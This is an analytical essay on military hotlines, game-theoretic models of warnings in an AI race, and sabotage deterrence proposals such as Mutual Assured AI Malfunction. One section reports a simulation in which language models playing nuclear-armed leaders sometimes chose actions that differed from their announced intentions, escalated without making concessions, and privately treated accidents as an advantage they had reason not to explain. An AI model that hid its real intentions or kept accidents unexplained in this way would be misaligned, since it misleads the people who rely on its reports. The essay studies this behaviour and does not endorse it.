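On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 surveillance aircraft about 70 miles from the Chinese island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the damaged American aircraft landed without permission at a military airfield on the island. China held the 24 crew members for eleven days. The two governments had set up a telephone line between their presidents in 1998 and had an agreement on maritime safety talks, but neither helped much in the first hours. The American ambassador, Joseph Prueher, was a retired admiral who knew senior Chinese officers, but they did not answer his calls. The crew went home after the United States sent a letter saying it was "very sorry" for the pilot's death and for landing without clearance.

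The American and Chinese defence ministries agreed on a direct telephone link in 2008, and in 2014 they added rules for encounters at sea and notices of major military activities. Most of these arrangements were voluntary. Kurt Campbell, the White House's coordinator for Asia, said in 2021 that a line to Beijing had rung in an empty room "for hours upon hours".

After Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022, China cancelled talks between military commanders, defence policy talks and the maritime safety meetings. On 4 February 2023 an American fighter jet shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. Immediately afterwards, the US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart. China declined, and its defence ministry said that the Americans had not created a proper atmosphere for dialogue.

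American officials argued that the US and Chinese militaries met too often to go without working lines. A collision might kill someone, and each government would then have to judge the other's intentions from incomplete reports. In October 2023 the Pentagon said it had recorded more than 180 risky Chinese interceptions of American aircraft in two years, more than in the previous decade.

Chinese officials and analysts blamed the danger on American patrols close to China's coast. At a conference in Singapore in June 2023, the Chinese defence minister, Li Shangfu, said that the best way to avoid accidents was for foreign warships and aircraft to stay away. On this view, an emergency line might persuade American commanders that they could continue the patrols at little risk, while some uncertainty about China's response might keep them cautious. Refusing calls also let Beijing show displeasure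 without using force.

Neither explanation fits the record completely. The Americans resumed surveillance flights about a month after the collision in 2001 and kept flying while the talks were suspended in 2022 and 2023, so silence did little to deter them. But the Pentagon dated the rise in risky interceptions to the autumn of 2021, almost a year before Beijing cut off the talks, so the lack of talks cannot have started it. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in California on 15 November 2023 to restore the contacts. The two top military officers spoke in December, and the maritime safety talks resumed the following April. American officials then reported fewer dangerous interceptions. Xi may have ordered his pilots to be more careful as part of the same political decision, so the lines may explain only part of the decline.

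### What makes a line usable

The Soviet and Chinese lines differed less in their equipment than in the arrangements around them.

| Arrangement | Who handles messages | Routine traffic | Agreed occasion for use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington–Moscow hotline | Military translators on duty at all hours | Hourly tests | Left to the leaders in 1963; nuclear accidents and warning alarms added in 1971 |
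| Incidents at Sea agreement | Naval attachés and visiting officers | Annual review meetings | Dangerous encounters between ships or aircraft |
| Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers | Watch officers on duty at all hours | Treaty notices | Missile launches and other listed events |
| American–Chinese defence telephone link | Officials who first arrange a call | Occasional calls between senior officers | Mostly left to each government |

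Named staff and routine traffic keep the machines working and also help both sides interpret messages. An operator who handles hundreds of ordinary notices learns what a normal one looks like, and a rival is less likely to see any single message as a manoeuvre. If a line carries only bad news, officials may take the call itself as a sign of crisis.

Agreed triggers are easiest to write for events that both sides would recognise, such as a missile launch. Dangerous behaviour by an AI system is harder to define, which is a problem for the AI incident channel that the United States and China agreed to in 2026.

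Authority to answer may be the hardest feature to provide. Robert Kennedy could speak for the president, and Dobrynin could reach Khrushchev, although neither could conclude an agreement alone. In 2001 Chinese officers could say little to Prueher until their political leaders had decided on a position. No treaty can make leaders decide faster, but they can decide some things beforehand, such as giving a watch officer standing permission to send factual notices. The officer can then report that an aircraft is missing while ministers are still arguing about who was at fault.

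## Models and simulations of warnings in an AI race

A rival that receives a warning over an emergency line still has to decide whether to slow down. No AI race has yet finished, so researchers study that decision with game theory and simulated crises. Depending on the model, a rival that becomes more afraid of disaster slows down, carries on or speeds up.

### A game between two labs

Suppose two labs each choose whether to race or pace. If both pace, there is no disaster and each gets 6. If at least one races, disaster occurs with probability p and both get 0. If they escape disaster, a lone racer gets 10 and its rival gets 2, while two racers get 5 each. The numbers are invented, and the table shows one lab's expected payoff.

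| | Rival paces | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Lab paces | 6 | 2 × (1 − p) |
| Lab races | 10 × (1 − p) | 5 × (1 − p) |

A lab that expects its rival to pace does best by pacing only if p is at least 0.4. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when p is below 0.4 and a stag hunt when it is above. A lab that expects its rival to race does best by racing too, however high p is, unless disaster is certain. The rival is already creating the danger, so by pacing the lab would give up its share of the prize without making anyone safer.

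Suppose a lab believes that p is 0.2, and its rival warns that p is 0.6. The more the lab trusts its rival, the further it moves its estimate towards 0.6.

| Weight given to the warning | New estimate of p | Payoff from racing if the rival paces | Best reply to pacing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.6 | 4 | Pace |
| Half | 0.4 | 6 | Either |
| A quarter | 0.3 | 7 | Race |

In the last row, the lab raises its estimate by half in response to the warning but still races. To raise such a sceptical lab's estimate to 0.4, the sender would have to claim that disaster was certain. An honest sender who expects the receiver to discount its claims therefore has a reason to exaggerate, which gives the receiver a reason to discount them further.

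The lab also needs some confidence that its rival will pace. If it puts p at 0.5 and thinks the rival is as likely to race as to pace, pacing is worth 3.5 and racing 3.75. If it thinks the rival is 70 per cent likely to pace, pacing is worth 4.5 and racing 4.25. A joint warning from competitors can raise both the weight a lab gives to the claim and its confidence that its rival will pace.

### When a rival doubts the evidence

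A lab's promise to behave well is usually cheap talk. A costly signal is more convincing, but Rosenstock points out in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) that sending one may leave a company unable to compete.

*A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, describes two competing labs that each have a private early warning system. Each lab decides whether to undertake a costly safety project and whether to share its evidence with the other. The model produces a "hysteresis trap", in which labs fear losing their place in the race and so set too high a risk threshold for acting. Even compelling warnings then fail to start coordinated safety work. In the game above, the equivalent would be a lab refusing to pace until p reached 0.8, although mutual pacing is already worthwhile at 0.4.

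The model also shows how a lab can damage its own credibility by disclosing only the evidence that makes a warning look more severe. Suppose a lab runs twenty tests for deceptive behaviour, gets four alarming results and shares only those four. A rival that suspects the lab of withholding results cannot tell whether it ran four tests or twenty. The rival will discount the four results even though they are genuine, and may distrust the lab next time even if it shares every result.

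According to the paper, a warning is most credible when the receiver is nearly able to verify the evidence itself. This is a problem for a leading lab, because the rivals furthest behind are probably the least able to check its claim and also have the most reason to suspect that it wants to protect its lead.

### Why fear of disaster may not slow the race

A receiver who fully believes a warning may still carry on. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) models two rivals who can each deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to perform all human cognitive tasks. The first to deploy takes most or all of the prize, but if the system is unsafe, both suffer the disaster.

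Suppose deployment costs 10, the system has an even chance of being safe, and disaster would cost each side 100. The winner takes everything. Whichever side deploys, both face an expected disaster cost of 50, so this cost cancels out when a rival compares leading with following. Leading is therefore better if a safe AGI would be worth more than 20, but deployment has a positive expected value only if it would be worth more than 120. Tan calls the range between these thresholds the "suicide region", because rivals there deploy even though they expect to lose by it.

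If a warning convinces both sides that a disaster would mean a loss of 200 instead of 100, the upper threshold rises to 220. The lower one stays at 20, so they deploy just as early as before. Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where a state can avoid the disaster by not striking first, so the prospect of a worse war gives each side more reason to wait.

The result becomes worse if each side thinks it is the more careful one. Suppose a lab believes its own system would be safe half the time and its rival's only 45 per cent of the time. It would then believe that deploying first reduces everyone's risk. Tan calls this extra incentive the "saviour premium". It grows with the loss a disaster would cause, so a more frightening warning can make the lab deploy sooner. In the example, the premium lowers the value at which the lab deploys from 20 to 10. If the loss would be 200, the lab deploys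 at any positive value.

Tan therefore expects little from a warning shot, a harmful but limited event that shows people a larger danger, because it would leave the winner's prize intact. Each side might race harder if it blamed the accident on the kind of carelessness it expected from its rival. The AI incidents of 2026 are a better test of that prediction than the equations are.

Tan's conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that the rival will accelerate regardless. He contrasts his model with one by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which the players choose before the race begins and cooperation can be stable if the harm from a disaster exceeds the advantage of moving first. His result therefore applies best to a late warning, sent after each side has concluded that the other will deploy whatever happens.

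One proposal is to make a side that deploys an unsafe system forfeit a deposit, and to have the winner share the prize with the loser. If the two sides split the prize equally, neither gains by rushing. An inspection showing that a rival is far behind would allow the leader to slow down, but a laggard that learned its rival was nearly ready might deploy an unsafe system first. The laggard could learn the same thing from a warning backed by test results.

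Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also model a race between firms and find that, above a critical market size, firms may race towards an outcome with negative expected value. They find that commitment devices, which bind firms to a course of action, can improve matters in some environments.

### Speed, secrecy and detection

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can choose any speed, from a complete pause to full speed, and change it as the race goes on. Safety research advances at its own steady rate. Disaster becomes possible only when the more capable firm's technology gets ahead of safety research, and the risk generally rises with the gap. A disaster ends both firms' profits, so a leader can protect itself by slowing down.

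More danger makes restraint easier in this model. When the danger is low, the firms cannot sustain pacing, because either would gain by breaking away. At intermediate levels, mutual racing and mutual pacing are both stable, meaning neither firm could gain by changing its plan alone. When the danger is high enough, constant racing is no longer stable, because a leader would gain by pausing briefly even if its rival never did.

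In one intermediate example, a firm with a small lead slows down and lets its rival catch up. If the rival then slows down too, both stay safe. If the rival always races, the leader ends up about 1.5 per cent worse off than if it had raced from the start, and that small loss is enough to deter it from slowing down. The model contains no messages, but the firms are in effect in a stag hunt, where a public joint warning would seem most useful.

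If capabilities are already far ahead of safety, the leader keeps racing even under the strategy that otherwise supports pacing. Waiting for safety to catch up would cost too much profit and leave the firm exposed to disaster in the meantime. A warning at that stage could come too late to slow the leader, even if it were true and believed.

A firm that secretly breaks an agreement to slow down gains a larger lead the longer it goes unnoticed. Suppose two firms agree to advance only as fast as safety does, at a fraction g of their top speed. One secretly races at top speed, and the other notices only after a delay L, because it sees the cheat's models only when they are deployed. By then the cheat has a lead of L(1 − g). If g is one half and the delay is six months, the cheat has done six months of full-speed work while its rival has done three. If both firms then race at top speed, the three-month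 gap remains. If the rival had noticed after one month, the gap would be about two weeks.

When the danger is low, pacing fails even with fast detection, but when it is high enough, pacing can last however long detection takes. In between, pacing can last only if the detection delay stays within a limit, which depends on how dangerous the firms think racing is. Under Fudenberg and Koh's formula, this limit is about seven times as long when the rate of disaster is 0.9 as when it is 0.6, assuming that the rate is constant, g is one half, and the profit and discount values are those in their intermediate example. Firms that take a warning more seriously can therefore tolerate slower detection. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working within the companies could shorten the delay by reporting on models before deployment.

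The model fixes the rate of safety progress, so it does not allow for firms that pause to do more safety research. It also counts only the firms' lost profits. If firms cared about the harm to everyone else, pacing would be easier to sustain.

### One lab's restraint and a common rule

With more than two labs, one company's decision to slow down may achieve little. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) compares three racing labs with three labs under a common rule. The labs go through a "takeoff period", which starts with AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses how much of its computing power to devote to making its AI more capable. Faster labs are more likely to win a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab destroys what all of them stand to gain.

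In Gan's model, racing labs finish in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. A common rule that maximises their joint payoff extends this to 69 months and cuts the chance to 4.1 per cent. Only the figures for the common rule are results, because Gan took the 18 months and 75 per cent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and adjusted the strength of competition until the racing labs chose that speed. If the period were shorter than about 13 months, no strength of competition would reproduce the assumed behaviour.

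The 4.1 per cent figure also depends on the assumptions that safety knowledge grows steadily and that the danger ends when the period does. Gan presents the figures as a scenario, and they are best read as an illustration of how large the gap could be.

Gan separates two causes of the gap in catastrophe risk. A racing lab counts only its own share of the losses its speed may cause, and it also wants to beat the others to the prize. Removing the prize contest first closes more than 90 per cent of the gap when the original risk is 75 per cent, and 69 per cent when it is 25 per cent. The contest accounts for less of the gap if Gan removes the other cause first. Averaging the two orders attributes 65 per cent of the gap to the contest at the higher original risk and 44 per cent at the lower.

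A warning can change a lab's estimate of the danger without changing the reward for winning the race. If one lab alone adopts the slower pace in response, the others slow down only partly, so the industry gets only part of the benefit of a common rule. For the same reason, Gan expects little slowing from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that six companies signed in September 2026. It provides for safety audits but sets no limit on speed.

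### The argument that states would choose to stop

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that self-interest could lead rival states to accept a moratorium on superintelligence, AI that far outperforms humans in virtually all economically relevant work. In their model, two states each choose once whether to race or pause. A state that races has a better chance of winning, but if it wins, there is a 15 per cent chance that it loses control. A state that pauses and still wins does so safely.

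The result turns on how bad losing control would be compared with how good a safe victory would be. If a safe victory is worth 1, the formulas give these thresholds for two equally capable states:

| Conditions | Cost at which a state pauses if its rival does | Cost at which it pauses whatever its rival does |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, low technological uncertainty | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner takes all, moderate technological uncertainty | 0.8 | 2.2 |
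| Loser keeps 30 per cent of the prize, low technological uncertainty | 0.8 | 5.9 |

Between the two thresholds in each row, the states are in a stag hunt, so a moratorium depends on trust. A smaller advantage for the winner lowers both thresholds. Reassurance can therefore help. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider how the United States could show that it would not use powerful AI to threaten other nations' survival.

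A large lead makes agreement harder because the laggard has more to gain from racing. Suppose the leader would win 88 per cent of the time if both states made the same choice, under the conditions in the first row. The leader would then pause whatever its rival did if the harm from losing control exceeded about 1.4. The laggard would keep racing, even against a paused leader, until the harm reached about 3.6. If the harm were 2, only the leader would pause, so a warning would have to persuade the laggard more than the leader.

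Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments increasingly see loss of control as harmful. They cite open letters, opinion polls, the 2023 Bletchley Declaration (in which 28 countries raised concerns about catastrophic AI risks) and the safety institutes that governments then founded. This is weak evidence that a moratorium is near. Founding an institute is a much smaller sacrifice for a government than giving up a race, and Tan observes that the American and Chinese efforts accelerated in 2024 and 2025 while experts were warning of the dangers. Also, public concern matters in the model only if it changes how leaders weigh disaster against victory.

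The model's assumptions about a pause are also generous. Under the conditions in the first row, a paused state still beats an equally capable racing rival about 18 per cent of the time, which fits careful development better than a ban. A state that stopped completely would have no such chance, so it would need a stronger reason to stop alone. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and its game has only one round, so neither state can watch the other and respond.

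### Where the models part ways

Most of the disagreement comes from what each model assumes about the effect of one side's restraint.

| Model | If one side holds back | What could restrain the race |
|---|---|---|
| Tan | Its rival deploys, with the same risk to both unless one is more careful | Liability for the deployer and a shared prize |
| Fudenberg and Koh | A leader lowers the risk, at least until its rival catches up | Enough danger and, in the middle range, quick detection |
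| Gan | The other labs slow only part of the way | A rule on speed that binds every lab |
| Roussel and colleagues | The risk falls because the careful side may win | A high enough perceived cost of disaster and, in the middle range, trust |

In Tan's model, neither side can reduce the danger by waiting, so learning how large the danger is doesn't make either of them wait. In the models of Roussel and colleagues and of Fudenberg and Koh, a careful player can make itself safer, so the same information can change its choice. This assumption is more plausible when the leader is well ahead and can delay without another lab immediately releasing something equally dangerous, while Tan's is more plausible when several labs are nearly ready. This is another reason to warn early, before rivals have concluded that somebody will build the system anyway.

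The size of the prize and how it is divided matter in all four models, but none of the models can show whether real executives expect the winner to take everything, or how a warning would change their minds.

### Language models in a nuclear crisis

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Payne had language models play the leaders of two nuclear-armed states. He used GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

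On every turn, each player assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the program replaced a player's choice with a more aggressive one, and only that player knew it was an accident.

Payne found that threats provoked counter-escalation more often than compliance. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 per cent of the 268 actions at the nuclear level, which ranged from alerts to strikes, and after 18 per cent of those that reached tactical nuclear use. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession or surrender. When models backed down, they only reduced the violence.

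Deadlines changed the results sharply. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against other models but won six of eight games with a deadline. In one of these, it showed restraint for 18 turns and then launched a large nuclear attack near the end, when its opponent had predicted a conventional one. An accident turned the attack into all-out war. Payne cautions that the deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, so he could not fully separate their effect from that of other scenario details.

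In their private reasoning, the models sometimes treated their own accidents as an advantage, for example because the opponent might now think them reckless. This matters for incident notification because a player who sees an accident as an advantage has a motive not to explain it.

Payne also suggests that credibility can speed up a conflict. When Claude played itself, both sides were highly credible, and they reached nuclear use by the fourth turn. But when GPT-5.2 played itself, both sides were also credible, and the game lasted 40 turns. One such game per model is too little evidence for a general rule.

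The simulation shows how three models behaved under particular instructions. It is useful to governments considering such systems for advice in a crisis. It provides much less evidence about human leaders, who have to answer to colleagues and voters and could die in a war they start. Kennedy and Khrushchev both made concessions over Cuba, but the models made none. Payne also cites an experiment by Lamparth and colleagues in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China.

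The models had also probably learned from many texts about nuclear strategy. Gemini's stated strategy of cultivating a reputation for unpredictability may therefore repeat Schelling's ideas rather than independently support them. The simulation tested threats between enemies competing for territory, so it offers little evidence about warnings of a danger that both sides share.

### People playing an AI race

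In role-play exercises, people play competing companies and governments. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) reports that theft was one of the most common events across all its games. Players stole a model's weights, which are the numbers that make up a trained AI system, or confidential methods for building one. They often did this in secret, and their victims discovered late in the game that their earlier successes might have been for nothing.

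Such thefts would complicate a warning. A leader may think it has time for a pause when its rival already has a copy of its best model. It may also take the rival's sudden progress as proof that the rival broke an agreement. The paper describes poor security as one of the most likely causes of a slide into conventional or nuclear war late in an AI race. It recommends rules requiring companies to be more open, at least with government officials, and supports government AI offices that have technical staff.

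Role-play can reveal problems that a model's designer left out, such as theft, which none of the four models above includes. But players know they are in a game, and the organisers choose which moves are available, so the frequency of theft in these exercises is a reason to plan for it but not an estimate of how often it would happen in a real race.

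## Threats of sabotage and promises of restraint between states

Players in AI race exercises often stole from their rivals. A real government that feared a rival's lead might go further and sabotage the rival's project, or start a war to stop it. Two proposals address that fear with nearly opposite messages. In one, each state warns that it will sabotage any rival's bid to dominate the others through AI. In the other, the leading state promises never to use such dominance to threaten its rivals' survival.

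### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Schmidt and Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, proposes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. They argue that a state with sole control of superintelligence could develop new weapons faster than others could counter them, and might disable its rivals' nuclear forces. If that state lost control of the system, its rivals would suffer too. Rivals therefore have a reason to stop the project whether they expect it to succeed or to go wrong.

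States may also have the means to sabotage a rival's AI development. Frontier AI depends on huge data centres that are hard to hide, on a fragile supply of chips and on companies with weak security. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) add in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that defending all of this would take so much time and effort that a developer would fall behind. A government that expects sabotage should therefore see little point in bidding for dominance.

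The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction, in which each nuclear power holds back because the other could retaliate after an attack. Under MAIM, a state instead acts before its rival finishes an AI project. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

The plan includes an escalation ladder that runs from covert sabotage through open cyberattacks to physical strikes and wider hostilities. By starting low, the attacker gives its rival a chance to back down and shows that it is willing to go higher. The main red line is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research entirely on their own.

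A state's readiness to sabotage rival projects that seek AI dominance has to be common knowledge to deter them. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a short public version of the argument, urges the United States to make its position on such projects clear. Each state also has to see enough of its rival's work to tell a bid for dominance from an ordinary chatbot service. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang therefore favour inspections. They also want states to build data centres in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people, and advise against defences so strong that a rival would take them for preparations for a bid for dominance.

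### A line that nobody can see

A threat deters best if the target can recognise the line before crossing it. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), from a research institute that favours preventing advanced AI development altogether, sets out seven conditions for deterrence and finds the red line the weakest part of the plan. Developers hand research over to their models a little at a time, so a country could approach full automation in steps too small to justify an attack. Capabilities also tend to advance together, so a model that writes better software will probably be better at AI research too, and developers can extend its abilities after training in ways they did not foresee. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think coding agents may already have started the shift to automated research, which would leave little time to agree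 on a threshold.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a threat can work without an exact line. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have not said how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. But attacking a power grid is a distinct act that the attacker knows it has chosen, while a laboratory whose models do 70 per cent of its research in one month and 75 per cent in the next has taken no such distinct step. Ambiguity has also failed before. In July 1914 Grey did not make clear what Britain would do, and the Germans misjudged it.

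Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that early, limited sabotage would show a rival where the line was. Critics such as Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, had objected that attacks are hard to trace, and Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM does not depend on anyone knowing who was responsible. Both claims can't be true of the same attack, because anonymous sabotage may delay a project, but the target cannot tell whose line it has crossed and may think its own equipment has failed.

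Even a clear line is of little use if rivals cannot see when a state crosses it. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) points out that chips and data centres, which are relatively easy to watch, may be poor guides to progress. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model it had developed for considerably less than American companies were spending on theirs, and senior American officials said they were surprised. Developers may also spread their work over many sites, and governments have reason to hide it or put out false reports. Spies who can watch a project can probably also steal from it, so the target cannot easily tell monitoring from theft.

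An invented example shows how poor visibility could lead to an attack. Suppose a government thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that its rival is close to dominance. Its intelligence service would raise the alarm 80 per cent of the time if the rival was close and 20 per cent of the time if it was not. After an alarm, the chance that the rival is close is 31 per cent. If the government rates the harm of being dominated at 100 and the harm of a preventive attack at 20, attacking does less expected harm whenever that chance is above 20 per cent. The government would therefore attack after an alarm, even though more than two-thirds of alarms are false. If inspections cut the false-alarm rate to 5 per cent, alarms would come about half as often and nearly two in three would be right.

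MIRI finds the argument for inspections circular. The threat of sabotage is supposed to get a state access to a rival's projects, but the state needs that access to know when to carry out the threat. Hendrycks and Khoja think espionage would be enough at first and formal verification could follow. They also expect a recursion to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to respond. If it took days or weeks, as some critics fear, spies and inspectors wouldn't be much help.

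The rival can make the same calculation. If it expects an attack after any alarm, it has a reason to attack first, like Schelling's householder facing the burglar. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that this danger comes from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. That is a fair reply to anyone who blames MAIM for the danger, but it doesn't show that open threats would reduce it. Once both states have announced that they are ready to sabotage each other, either may mistake an ordinary fault for sabotage.

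### What the target gains by stopping

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argue in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* that the threat of sabotage gives a state little reason to halt its AI programme, because the state loses the programme whether it halts or is sabotaged. Better intelligence would not solve this problem.

Suppose dominance is worth 100 to a state, finishing the project costs 5, and sabotage has a 90 per cent chance of succeeding. Carrying on is worth 5 on average, while stopping is worth nothing. The chance of successful sabotage would have to exceed 95 per cent before stopping became the better choice. But if the state were sure to gain 10 by stopping, for instance because its rival would stop too, stopping would be better even at 90 per cent.

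MIRI doubts that sabotage could be so reliable. In exercises described in the critique, American and Chinese players commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects, and both countries carried on at a slower pace. MIRI expects that a state would also have to threaten to punish its rival by attacking other assets, which would carry more risk of war than threatening only to make the project fail. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM would still be useful if it only slowed a rival, because the rival would have to spend money on defences and might choose less dangerous methods.

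The possibility of nuclear war makes the threat both frightening and hard to believe. Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, splits the argument into three claims, treating the United States as the leader, and gives each a rough probability:

- There is a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence.
- If so, there is a 60 per cent chance that China would delay American AI by at least six months through attacks.
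- If it did, there is a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war.

Multiplying these gives Delaney's estimate of about a 25 per cent chance that MAIM would work as described. The same figures imply about a 17 per cent chance that China would attack and the United States would not back down. These are personal judgements, and the claims depend on one another, because China is less likely to attack if it expects fierce retaliation. Still, anyone who accepts these estimates has to weigh the chance of a slower race against the risk of a confrontation between nuclear powers.

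Other analysts doubt the premise or the remedy. In Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence, which would give rivals less reason to panic. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, thinks MAIM's basic threat is not credible short of nuclear use. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient. Under MAIM, a rival might see those defences as the start of a bid for dominance.

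### How often threats succeed

MAIM is usually described as deterrence, but it would require states that are already building powerful AI to stop. Schelling called this compellence, and thought it was usually harder than deterrence because the target has to be seen to give way.

The political scientist Todd Sechser collected more than 200 cases from 1918 to 2001 in which one state demanded that another change its behaviour and threatened force. In a 2013 analysis with Matthew Fuhrmann, threats by nuclear states succeeded about 20 per cent of the time and threats by other states about 32 per cent. The figures probably understate how well threats work, because a government that expects a threat may give way before anyone makes a demand, and such cases leave little record.

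Targets may resist a threat even when they believe it. In earlier work, Sechser argued that they may resist a powerful state because they fear that giving in once would invite further demands. This worry would be especially strong in an AI race, because a country that halted its programme under threat might be too weak to refuse whatever its rival asked for next.

### Four ways to make a promise costly

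A state leading the AI race can instead try to remove its rivals' reason to attack. Patell and Guest use Quek's four types of costly signal to examine how the United States could make a promise of restraint believable. The types differ in when the sender bears the loss and whether its later conduct affects that loss.

| Signal | When the state pays | AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only if it breaks the promise | A public pledge to respect other states' sovereignty, with a law that makes presidents consult Congress before a first strike |
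| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | Money spent on research into AI models that refuse to help with such a strike |
| Installment cost | Later, whatever it does | Yearly payments for outside inspectors at its data centres |
| Reducible cost | Now, but it recovers the payment by keeping the promise | AI chips in another country's custody |

Sunk and installment costs work better for threats than for promises of restraint. A state that is bluffing about a threat would rather save the money. But peaceful and aggressive leaders both want to avoid a preventive attack, and the aggressive leader wants this more because it hopes to exploit its advantage later. It will therefore spend at least as much as a peaceful leader would to signal restraint.

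Tying hands can work if the penalty for breaking the promise exceeds the gain. Suppose an aggressive leader would gain 100 by breaking its promise. With a penalty of 60, it would still come out 40 ahead and break the promise, but with a penalty of 120 it would lose 20, so it would keep it. A peaceful leader would make and keep the same promise, so the rival can rely on the promise even though it still can't tell which kind of leader it faces.

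Much of the penalty for breaking a public promise is an audience cost, and scholars disagree about how large such costs are. Fearon's theory implies that democracies should make more credible threats, because voters can remove leaders who back down. Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard replied in 2011 that leaders usually make threats vague enough to back out of, and that voters care more about whether a policy is good than whether it matches earlier statements. In 2012 Trachtenberg examined about a dozen crises between great powers and found little evidence that audience costs were decisive in any of them. The same year, Sechser and Alexander Downes found that democracies' threats were no more successful than those of other states.

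Survey experiments give Fearon more support. Michael Tomz reported in 2007 that Americans disapproved more of a president who made a threat and backed down than of one who stayed out from the start. But a drop in approval in a survey may be too small to affect a leader who fears war. Kennedy did feel bound by his September warnings over Cuba, but they had not stopped Khrushchev.

Promises of restraint probably carry smaller audience costs than threats do. Patell and Guest cite a survey experiment in which audience costs helped make assurances credible, but they doubt that Americans would punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary if doing so seemed to benefit the country.

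### When the power or the leader changes

A penalty large enough to deter a state from breaking its promise today may not be large enough later. Patell and Guest call this the power-shift problem. If powerful AI raises the gain from breaking the promise from 100 to 500, a penalty of 120 no longer restrains an aggressive leader. The penalty may also shrink, because other states may no longer be strong enough to impose it.

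In the type-shift problem, the leader's intentions change. An election may bring in a more aggressive president, or a peaceful one may grow more ambitious as dominance comes within reach. If the penalty would not restrain such a leader, the rival in the model attacks when the chance of facing one is greater than the cost of attacking divided by the loss from domination. In the earlier example, where the cost of attacking is 20 and the loss from domination is 100, that threshold is one in five.

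Patell and Guest see more promise in reducible costs, because they don't depend on angry voters or foreign opinion. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it did not control and use them remotely. If it broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy them. But losing chips that are valuable now might matter little to a country with powerful AI, and that country might be able to take them back by force. It would have to do so while attacking its rival, though, which would be harder than attacking the rival alone.

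A state could also try to make breaking the promise impossible by building weapons that fire only after an enemy attack, or AI models that refuse to help with aggression. However, developers can't yet make models refuse reliably, and a rival would have to be sure that the state had no secret model without the restriction. Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to accept such limits today. They also warn that some gestures could backfire. For example, if the Pentagon announced special rules for weapons invented by AI, rivals might conclude that such weapons were on the way.

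Reassurance is easier when rivals are uncertain. Suppose a rival is 70 per cent sure that AI could bring dominance, 70 per cent sure that the United States would get there, and 50 per cent sure that the United States would then use its power against the rival. The combined danger is about 25 per cent. If the rival would attack only when the danger exceeded 20 per cent, lowering its fear of American hostility from 50 to 40 per cent would bring the danger just below that threshold and prevent war. Ordinary diplomacy might achieve this, but a boast by one official could undo it.

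Hendrycks and Khoja say that states cannot trust promises of restraint, and that American promises would not reassure Russia. This seems too strong, since a rival may need only enough trust to make waiting better than war. Delaney expects that a promise could help a little, but finds it hard to imagine one that would still bind the United States after it had won the race.

### When companies and governments contradict each other

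A foreign government may judge a country's intentions by what its companies do. Patell and Guest cite a study by Xiao, who found that after Google DeepMind's AlphaGo program mastered the board game Go, Chinese military researchers treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power. An American company that announces a race to superintelligence could therefore undercut a reassurance from the State Department. Government actions can weaken a company's message too. In July 2025 the Pentagon announced awards of up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, so a rival may see even a cautious company's progress as military progress.

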